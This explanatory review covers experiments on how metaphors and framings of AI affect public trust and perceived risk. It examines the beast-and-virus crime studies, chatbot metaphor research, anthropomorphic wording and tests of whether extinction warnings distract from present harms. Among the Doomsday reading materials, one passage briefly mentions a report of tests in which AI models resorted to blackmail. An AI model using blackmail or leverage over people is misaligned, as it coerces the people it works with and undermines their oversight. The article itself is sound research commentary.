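# Experiments on AI metaphors, framings and public risk perception

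## What do these experiments test, and how?

In experiments on AI metaphors and framing, researchers vary how they describe artificial intelligence (AI) and measure whether people's opinions of it change. A journalist can call AI a tool, a brain or a threat to humanity, and researchers test whether the choice affects how much readers trust AI, fear it or want stricter laws. This research is recent. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested metaphors for chatbots in 2020, and in 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Much of the method, and some of the disagreement, comes from older work on politics and crime.

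### Metaphors and frames

In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out the theory of conceptual metaphor, which holds that people understand one thing in terms of another. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, illustrate it with ideas as food: people "digest" information and complain of "warmed-over" theories. Lakoff and Johnson's best-known example, raised at a workshop described in AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025), is argument as war. According to the theory, people carry conclusions over from the familiar thing to the abstract one, so they would argue less aggressively if they thought of an argument as a dance. Thinking of an economic crisis as bad weather would suggest that nobody can prevent it, while thinking of it as a disease would suggest that a government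 might cure it.

Framing is the wider term. It means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out, by changing either the words or the content. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people rated ground beef more highly when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat", though the meat and the facts were the same. An article about AI and job losses, however, contains different facts from an article about AI and extinction. If readers of the two articles come away with different worries, they may have learned different things, so an experimenter can't attribute the difference to wording.

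Brugman and colleagues pooled 91 experiments on political metaphors, with 34,783 participants. In 55 of them, the researchers used metaphorical words, such as "under fire" and "casualties" to describe the euro crisis. In the other 36, the metaphor was in how the text treated its subject. For example, a report that dwells on candidates' tactics treats an election as a war, even if it contains no military vocabulary. Brugman and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the answers. It was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for metaphorical treatment. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these are differences of 1 point and 5.5 points. The larger effect is harder to interpret because a report about tactics usually differs in content from a report about policies.

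### The beast and the virus

The standard experiment on metaphor and policy is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime statistics. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, made up 74% of the proposals in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. The rest favoured social reform. Only 15 students identified the metaphor as an influence on their answer; most pointed to the statistics.

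Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested what caused the gap. Calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" just once, in the opening sentence, was enough to produce it (71% and 54%). When participants instead supplied a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report with no metaphor, there was no real gap (64% and 65%). The word apparently had to describe crime to make a difference. In another pair of experiments, a metaphor at the start of the report affected which information people wanted to look up, but one at the end did not.

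The main experiments lacked a neutral version, so a reader could not tell whether the beast metaphor had moved people towards enforcement or the virus metaphor had moved them away from it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that called crime "a problem", and two of its four experiments also recorded people's preferences before the reading. It used a list of five crime policies from *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), a sequel in which participants chose among solutions instead of proposing their own. Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments, the last and largest of which had 1,026 participants. Reading about crime did shift preferences towards enforcement, whichever version people read. On a scale from 0 (a person's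 top two choices are both reforms) to 2 (both are enforcement), Dutch participants moved from 1.16 to 1.44 and American participants from 0.75 to 1.15.

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) attributed the missing effect to one item on the list. In 2011 people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as leaning towards enforcement (59 on a scale of 0 to 100), but a new sample in 2014 rated them as leaning towards reform (37). Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the programmes as reform, counted only each person's first choice, and pooled data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. They found a small effect, with 34.0% of the beast group choosing enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus group in the same data had chosen enforcement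 more often than the beast group.

The new ratings gave a reason to reclassify the answer, but a result that reverses depending on how one answer is classified is fragile. A further experiment provides better evidence. It dropped that answer and offered 521 people a choice between street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group, a gap that chance alone would produce about four times in a hundred.

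Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the original experiment with 115 German speakers and reported a successful replication. However, they excluded the quarter of the answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, and they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction and so makes it easier for such a difference to count as significant. With the mixed answers included, the difference was not significant. Together, these studies suggest that the metaphor probably has an effect, but one well below the 18 points in the first experiment. Flusberg and colleagues, one of whom is Thibodeau, also report small average effects in all three of the pooled analyses they cite on metaphor and persuasion.

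### The metaphors people already have

People also bring metaphors of their own. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like...". From more than 12,000 people they obtained 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped the answers by similarity of meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by discussion into 20 dominant metaphors. A selection shows the range:

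| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear change |
| Brain | 10% | no clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | fell |
| Assistant | 8% | rose |
| Robot | 8% | rose |
| Computer | 7% | fell |
| Teacher | 3% | rose |
| Friend | 2% | rose |
| God | 1% | rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear change |

None of the 20 metaphors describes AI as a threat to humanity as such. The closest are the robot metaphor, which included some Terminators, and the "lifeform" metaphor (2%), which covers things that may grow beyond human control. The thief metaphor describes AI as taking people's work and livelihoods. It was the rarest of the 20, with 57 answers, although AIhub's account of a talk by Cheng lists it among the predominant metaphors.

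Cheng and colleagues also scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. To score human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. Over the period, which ended in August 2024, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

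The metaphors also correlated with attitudes toward AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools accounted for 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 10% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. Adding the metaphors and their three scores raised those figures to 21% and 18%. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent trusted it more. Trust was higher among people who used the metaphors "God" and "brain", and much lower among those who used "thief".

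The survey by Cheng and colleagues cannot show that calling AI a friend makes people trust it. People who already trust AI may choose the word "friend" for that reason, or good experiences with a chatbot may have produced both the trust and the word. Cheng and colleagues controlled for how many AI tools people knew or used, but not for how well those tools had served them. They also surveyed new people each month, so they could not test whether a person's trust changed after their metaphor did. Every participant wrote the metaphor before answering the trust questions, so writing it may have influenced their answers. Cheng and colleagues state that their data do not support causal conclusions. They advise designers to choose figurative language with care because it may affect users, which is reasonable but still needs to be tested in an experiment.

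### Three designs and one hospital

Suppose a hospital is about to use an AI program to read X-rays. Its managers wonder whether patients will trust the program more if a leaflet calls it "a tireless junior doctor".

They could toss a coin for each of 600 patients. Patients who get heads read the junior-doctor leaflet, while those who get tails, the control group, read the same leaflet with the words "a computer program" instead. Suppose average trust is 62 out of 100 in the first group and 58 in the control group. Since only the coin decided who read what, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences, so the four-point gap estimates the effect of the phrase. The choice of control matters, though. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because the swap also changes how vivid and how serious the crime seems.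 "A computer program" also has its own associations.

Suppose the managers also measure trust before the reading and find that it is 55 in both groups. Without a control group, they would attribute the full seven-point rise to the phrase. But three of those points came from reading a leaflet, with or without the phrase, just as Steen and colleagues' participants shifted towards enforcement whatever the report called crime. Asking before and after measures change more precisely, but it also alerts people to what the study is about.

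*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by Hou and colleagues, reports a before-and-after experiment on anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as having human abilities or traits. Besides the packets that differed in such language, the researchers included a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe risks from AI to check that one reading session could shift answers. Without this check, a finding of no change may only mean that the questionnaire was too insensitive to detect a change.

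The cheapest method is to show patients both leaflets and ask which is more convincing. If 70% pick the junior doctor leaflet, the managers know which one patients prefer, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Much message testing, the comparison of messages on an audience, works this way. In MaxDiff, for instance, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling item from small sets.

### Luck, politeness and paid volunteers

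Two groups will differ somewhat by chance even if the leaflet being tested has no effect. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the leaflet had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Someone who asks 20 questions about a leaflet with no effect can therefore expect about one significant result by chance. An adjusted p-value corrects for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by that number. Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested five crime policies separately in their 2015 paper. The gap on economic policy had a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant on its own but rises to about 0.18 after the correction.

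A p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to find one. Steen and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, which is why they ran the fourth. A Bayes factor addresses this more directly by measuring how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 6 for "no effect" is therefore evidence that the leaflet did nothing, at least when compared with an effect of the size the researchers specified.

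Participants may also guess what answer the researcher wants and give it, which is called a demand effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, had some participants co-write a personal story about medical care delayed by budget cuts. Others read a ready-made story that also favoured science, and so gave the same hint about the desired answer. A third group co-wrote something with no policy content. If the personal story increases support more than both alternatives, a wish to please or the novelty of the writing task would not easily explain the difference.

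Most participants in this field come from online panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pay people small sums to answer surveys. Panels recruit people quickly and are more varied than groups of students. Researchers can also match a sample to the population on age or sex, but not on every trait. Frequent participants may have seen an experiment before, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked their 2015 participants whether they had already done a study about crime in a city.

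### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Experimenters can put very different questions to the patients once they have read the leaflet.

| Outcome | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Liking a product | Would you be happy to have this program read your X-ray? |
| Perceived likelihood of harm | How likely is it to miss a tumour? |
| Perceived severity of harm | If it missed one, how bad would that be? |
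| Policy support | Should the law require a doctor to check every result? |
| Action | Did the patient ask for a doctor's check, or write to a politician? |

A patient can like an AI program and still want a law to regulate it. A person can also think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and still consider extinction the worst possible outcome. Asking how "worried" that person is will mix the two judgements together.

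There is less evidence on the outcomes lower in the table. Of the 193 outcomes in Brugman and colleagues' collection of political experiments, about 74% were attitudes, 20% beliefs and 6% intentions, such as planning to vote. The metaphors had no significant effect on intentions, and none of the experiments measured actual political behaviour. Health researchers have occasionally measured what people do. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which women read a leaflet on breast self-examination that stressed either what they could gain by doing it or what they could lose by not doing it. Four months later, the women who had read about the losses were examining themselves more often. When other researchers pooled many such studies of messages about detecting disease, stressing losses had a very small advantage, which was statistically significant only for breast cancer.

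## Do metaphors and human-like wording change how people judge AI?

A metaphor can change how much people like a chatbot. There is much less evidence that metaphors or human-like wording change how dangerous people think AI is, partly because few researchers have studied this. The best-known experiment on AI metaphors measured only what people thought of a product.

### A travel bot described as a toddler

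Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people on Mechanical Turk to plan a holiday by chatting with a bot (*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*). Participants chose between New York, Berlin and Paris, then picked a hotel and two flights. The "bot" was really one of five customer-support workers, in what is known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. The workers replied in a neutral tone from a fixed list of hotels and flights, and they did not know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant. Every group therefore dealt with an agent that performed at a human level.

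Before the chat, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person. To choose the metaphors, the researchers used a psychological theory that people judge one another mainly on warmth (being good-natured and sincere) and competence (being intelligent, skilful and responsible). They had 50 other people rate each candidate metaphor and picked one for each combination:

| | Low competence | High competence |
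|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |
| Low warmth | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |

A control group read no metaphor.

The researchers compared two theories that make opposite predictions. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a bot introduced as a professional should seem better. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, so the same bot should seem better if it was introduced as a toddler.

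Study 1 had 140 participants, who rated how usable they expected the bot to be on a five-point scale. Expected usability was 2.41 among those who read a low-competence metaphor, 3.10 among those who read a high-competence one, and 2.99 in the control group. Calling the bot a toddler or a teenager lowered expectations, but calling it a professional or an executive made little difference because people already assumed it would be capable.

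After the chat, the order reversed, and intention to adopt (willingness to keep using the bot) averaged 4.25 after low-competence metaphors and 3.42 after high-competence ones, as contrast theory predicts. Warm metaphors had no detectable effect on intention to adopt, but they raised people's willingness to cooperate with the bot from 3.85 to 4.23, which fits assimilation theory better. Conversations were also longer with warm metaphors, averaging 101 words instead of 82.

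For Study 2, the researchers recruited 120 people and added three metaphors of intermediate competence: a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler differed significantly from any other metaphor, though Khadpe and colleagues describe the scores as declining steadily as expected competence rises. Cooperation scores did not decline steadily, since the lowest (3.52) was for the middle schooler, the metaphor with the second-lowest competence.

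Metaphors that set low expectations also made people less interested in trying the bot. In Study 3, 80 new participants read one of the four original metaphors and said how likely they were to try the bot, without using it. Their interest averaged 2.95 for high-competence metaphors and 1.5 for low-competence ones. A company that calls its bot a toddler might therefore attract far fewer users, even if those users like the bot. Khadpe and colleagues suggest starting with a metaphor that implies more competence and lowering expectations once the conversation begins, for example by having the bot say that it is still learning.

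### How strong is the evidence?

The four metaphors in Study 1 differ in age as well as in warmth and competence. The toddler and the teenager are young, while the professional and the executive are adults. People may be more patient with anything described as a child, or may find a toddler booking flights funny. The metaphors added in Study 2 also get older as they get more competent, so they don't separate age from competence. Because each combination of warmth and competence has only one metaphor, a result for "low warmth and high competence" can't be separated from the effect of describing the AI as a shrewd travel executive.

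There is also an error in how the researchers planned the size of Study 1. They wrote that 125 people would be enough to detect an effect of f = 0.05. This measure, Cohen's f, is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect among five groups at the usual significance threshold, the number of participants multiplied by f² must be about 12. The study would therefore have needed:

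12 ÷ 0.05² = 12 ÷ 0.0025 = 4,800 people

With 125 people, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about f = 0.31, six times larger.

The main result may still be true. Intention to adopt differed by 0.83 points between two groups of 56 people, which is a large gap. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 0.4 to 1.3 points. But in groups of this size, a gap must reach roughly 0.4 points to be statistically significant, so the study could have detected a smaller true effect only if chance exaggerated it. A larger replication might well find a smaller effect.

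Study 3 contains a statistical error too. Khadpe and colleagues report that warmth and competence together made people keener to try the bot than their separate effects would predict (F(1,100) = 1.54, p = 0.021). But an F of 1.54 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.22, which is not significant. The 100 degrees of freedom also don't match the sample, since 80 people in four groups would give 76. The effect of competence on its own is much too large (F = 42.96) for these errors to matter.

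A more basic limitation is that participants were not asked whether AI was dangerous or needed regulation. They said whether the bot was easy to use, whether they would use it again and whether they would help it. Someone pleasantly surprised by a travel bot could still become more worried about AI, and a bot that was described as a toddler but performed like an expert might even add to the worry.

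### What more capable agents would change

The contrast effect depends on what the agent can do. In Study 1, perceived usability rose from 2.41 before the chat to 4.02 after it among people who had read a low-competence metaphor, and from 3.10 to 3.58 among those who had read a high-competence one. Khadpe and colleagues argue that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent agent makes mistakes. On these averages, though, the bot exceeded both groups' expectations, by a wider margin where expectations were low.

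Khadpe and colleagues kept the bot's performance at a human level throughout and suggested varying it in future research. If a bot described as a toddler also performed like one, it would not pleasantly surprise people, and the metaphor would only put them off trying it.

An agent that does better than the hidden workers did might exceed expectations even when a company calls it a trained professional, and the high-competence metaphor would then lose its disadvantage. But people's expectations also rise with experience. Participants in 2020 who had read no metaphor thought the bot was roughly as competent as a recent graduate. Someone who now uses a chatbot every day may expect more than that, and may not believe a company that calls its product a toddler. We can't tell from the 2020 results whether agents' performance or people's expectations have risen more, so the results don't justify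 "describe your AI modestly" as a general rule.

### The same text with and without human-like wording

Khadpe and colleagues used metaphors that compared the bot to different kinds of people. Critics of AI coverage often worry more about ordinary verbs, as in "the system knows" or "the model decides". They argue that this wording makes readers trust AI too much.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested that claim on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of AI products, including two drones and two health advisers, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. Participants saw one product of each pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, and chose which they would trust more. If the wording had no effect, they would pick the product with the human-like description about half the time. They picked it 51.0% of the time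 when thinking of themselves as the user, and 50.9% when judging which product would work better for its users in general.

The results varied by product. In the first of two rounds, people chose the human-like description 57% of the time for recommendation systems but only 43% of the time for drones. In the second round, Inie and colleagues changed the type of human-like wording used for each product, and the preference against human-like descriptions of drones disappeared. With so many comparisons, some of this variation is probably chance. The products in each pair also did different things, and some participants said they distrusted both and had picked the less dangerous one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large general effect on trust, but it cannot show whether people thought either product was safe.

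*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026, is a better test of opinions about AI as a whole. Hou and colleagues recruited 900 Americans without a computer science background and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Each person read one of five packets of articles, seven or eight pages long. Four of the packets explained either recommendation systems or large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, in human-like or plain wording.

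The researchers edited the texts in two ways without changing the facts. They replaced verbs associated with people, so that "thinks about the problem" might become "processes the problem". They also changed who was acting, so that people used the AI to do something instead of the AI doing it. In a passage about what nobody fully understands about the models, they replaced how the models "think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them".

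Before and after reading, participants answered five groups of questions:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm: the user, the developer or the AI itself
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other experts
- how well safety testing works
- whether AI is good or bad for society

Hou and colleagues calculated 13 outcomes from the answers. When they combined the two technologies, the Bayes factors for 12 outcomes favoured no effect of human-like wording, by between 3.8 and 9.2 to 1. The factor was 8.2 for AI's impact on society and 7.1 for loss of control. The remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

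These numbers depend on Hou and colleagues' assumption that a typical effect would be about one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. That is a fairly large shift to expect from changing verbs. When they halved the assumed size and analysed each technology separately, there was still clear evidence of no effect for only 2 of 13 outcomes for LLMs and 3 of 13 for recommendation systems. Most of the others became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against effects of around half a point, but only weak evidence against small ones.

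Two features of the design may also have hidden an effect. Both versions of the LLM text kept terms such as "AI" and "deep learning", which already compare machines with people, so the plain version was not free of human-like language. Also, 89% of participants had used a chatbot before, and a single session averaging 38 minutes may do little to change an opinion based on months of use. Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure could still matter.

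### Reading about catastrophe

Ninety-seven people read the fifth packet, "Doomsday", which contained excerpts on catastrophic AI risks, an article about the warnings AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave when he left Google, and a report of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues did not write a milder version of these texts, so the packet differs from the others in its facts as well as its language.

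The published averages show how answers changed on three of the five-point questions:

| Outcome | Four explanatory packets | "Doomsday" packet |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society (higher is better) | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Belief that humans may lose control | −0.75 to −0.29 | −0.14 |

The result for society is the most convincing, because participants answered the same question before and after, and the Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000.

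The result for safety testing (Bayes factor 37) is weaker because the questions changed. Before reading, participants rated how far testing can eliminate flaws, stop hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they rated how far it can prevent harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Everyone got the two sets in the same order. If people think testing is worse at preventing false statements than at finding flaws, their scores would fall even if they had read nothing. Hou and colleagues could have avoided this by giving half the participants the second set first.

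Readers of the explanatory packets got the same questions in the same order as "Doomsday" readers. They became slightly more confident in testing, while "Doomsday" readers became less confident. A difference between the questions cannot explain these opposite changes, so the "Doomsday" packet probably did reduce confidence, at least compared with a neutral explanation.

The change in questions matters even more for the results on loss of control. Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the "Doomsday" group and found the evidence inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68. The questions before the reading were easy to agree with, such as whether AI can influence people's opinions, while those afterwards included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least in the "Doomsday" group, which had read about catastrophe. The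 reading may have increased fear of losing control without this showing in the results, because the later questions were harder to agree with. This is only a possibility, since the researchers did not report a direct test between the groups.

Some participants in the "Doomsday" study may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect), since several pages of warnings hinted at that answer and the explanatory packets did not.

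### Metaphors for bias and danger

Some researchers have tested metaphors for the harm AI does. The FrameWorks Institute, an American communications non-profit, surveyed 7,867 adults in three waves in 2022 and 2023 for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Some participants read that AI "echoes" society's biases, and others read that it "amplifies" them. A control group read nothing.

The echo message alone did not significantly raise agreement that biased generative AI causes harm (1.75% above the control group). A version with an added point about powerful people controlling society raised it significantly, by 6.5%. The amplification message lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%. The FrameWorks Institute recommends that campaigners use both metaphors and combine the echo with the point about power.

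These gains cannot be credited to the metaphors because the control group read nothing. Participants who read about echoes also learned that humans choose AI's data and that society's biases end up in its results. People told that AI is biased are more likely to say so afterwards, whatever the metaphor. In the third wave, the basic echo and amplification messages were nearly identical apart from the metaphor. Comparing them directly would have tested the wording much better, but the FrameWorks Institute reports only how each message compared with reading nothing.

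*Pandora's box* is a metaphor for danger that can't be undone once it is released. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample, people who read about AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. The questions covered developing, funding and banning AI, so this is evidence about views on policy as well as products. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect on their own. As with the beast and the virus, this comparison cannot show which description changed people's minds.

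Researchers have studied the metaphors most common in arguments about AI risk less. These include comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons or a new species, and calling competition between companies or countries an arms race. In a report on American attitudes to AI, GovAI (2019) concluded that communicating the dangers of a US–China arms race requires explaining policy trade-offs. That conclusion is about how to warn people of the rivalry, not whether the phrase "arms race" makes AI seem more dangerous.

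No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned these metaphors while keeping the facts the same. Most people do not already use them, since none of the 20 main metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected describes AI as a threat to humanity. The "Doomsday" packet included a comparison with nuclear weapons, but readers saw it among pages of other warnings, so the comparison's separate effect is unknown.

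## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet made readers more pessimistic about AI as a whole. Critics of such warnings make a narrower claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate risks. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Immediate risks are harms AI already causes or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

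### What the critics claim

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

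Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say the real dangers include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse corporate labs of publishing research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and warn regulators and the public not to be misled by it. Bender repeated the charge in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her view that companies direct attention elsewhere while "environmental destruction" and "labour exploitation" continue.

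Arguments that warnings of extinction distract from present harms combine a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions. The first is that people who read about extinction become less worried about present harms such as biased hiring software. The second is that editors, lawmakers and funders devote their limited space, time and money to extinction and neglect present harms, which could happen even if no reader's opinion changed.

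Even if warnings shift attention, this is a mistake only if existential risk deserves less attention than it gets. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Using commercial aviation as a rough guide, Price suggests that a risk to the whole species should be no higher than about one in ten million. This is a good argument against dismissing existential risk, but a newspaper or a parliament can't work out from it how to divide its time. Price recommends dealing with short-term and long-term risks together.

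### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

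Participants in the three treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short lead text. One group read warnings of existential risks, another read warnings of immediate risks, and the third read about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style or political slant. The experiments therefore test the effect of the facts and predictions people read, not the effect of how they are worded.

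Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions:

- capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

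The existential headlines did affect people's views of existential risk. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, measured on a five-point scale, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. Both increases remained significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.25).

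Participants still rated immediate risks higher than existential risks for capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried about present risks", but none of the three questions was about worry. The likelihood question also favoured immediate risks because it covered only the next ten years. Bias and misinformation already exist, while someone who fears extinction in 2060 should give it a low rating for that period. Participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact, but a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one terrible outcome would be far worse than another.

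For the distraction hypothesis, the important results are how the existential headlines changed ratings of *immediate* risks:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
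| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, these ratings should fall. Six of the seven rose, although only the first rise is significant after correction.

### The result that fits the hypothesis

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people judged, after reading about extinction, that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. A plausible reason is that losing a job may seem minor next to the end of humanity.

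The fall in Study 2 is clearly significant before adjustment, but the adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses significance. That is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because the adjustment reduces false positives and so also makes it easier to conclude that an effect is absent.

A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 did not repeat the result. The p-value shows roughly how large a fall Study 3 could have missed. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

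standard error = 0.11 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.145

interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 points, but it is compatible with a fall of 0.1 or a rise of 0.3. A rise would mean that warnings of extinction make people take immediate harms *more* seriously. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.05, so a small reduction in perceived impact is quite possible.

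The two results also differ by more than chance would easily explain, so the design may have mattered. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all those in Study 3 were American. Participants in Study 2 rated one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. The control group in Study 3 therefore read more statements about existential risk, which may have made immediate harms seem smaller to them too. That would hide an effect of the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this explanation.

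The paper's conclusion that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction is accurate, but its title, which states that existential risk narratives "do not distract", is stronger than the data allow. To show that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers first set the smallest change that would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Study 3 narrowly rules out a fall of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1, so it shows that any distraction is negligible only if falls smaller than 0.2 don't matter.

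### What five headlines cannot test

Each participant read just five headlines, once, which is much less exposure than the packet of articles in the "Doomsday" study, let alone months of news. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited through Prolific and balanced their samples only for gender and ideology.

The questionnaire also made distraction harder to detect. A distracted person wouldn't think about biased algorithms unless prompted, but the survey asked everyone directly about immediate risks. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas in real life people often have to choose which risk to read an article or sign a petition about.

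Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which forces a choice between them. They also asked about support for a petition and, in Study 2, for AI policies. These were among 19 outcome measures, and they preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. The article reports effects only for capability, likelihood and impact. The rankings would test more directly whether concern about one risk replaces concern about another.

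No formal reply to the paper appears to have been published. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of human-like descriptions of AI, treats the findings as evidence against the simple hypothesis that warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms, but considers the effects on funding, regulation and the public agenda unresolved. That is fair, since Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what journalists or politicians do.

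### Do the media and lawmakers neglect present harms?

Research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, suggests how distraction could work over a longer period. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes Swedish research in which issues that received more coverage came to seem more important to the public. If extinction filled the news for months, people might think less about other harms, even if no single article changed their opinions.

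News about AI became more alarming after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But these figures cover danger of every kind, from fraud to extinction.

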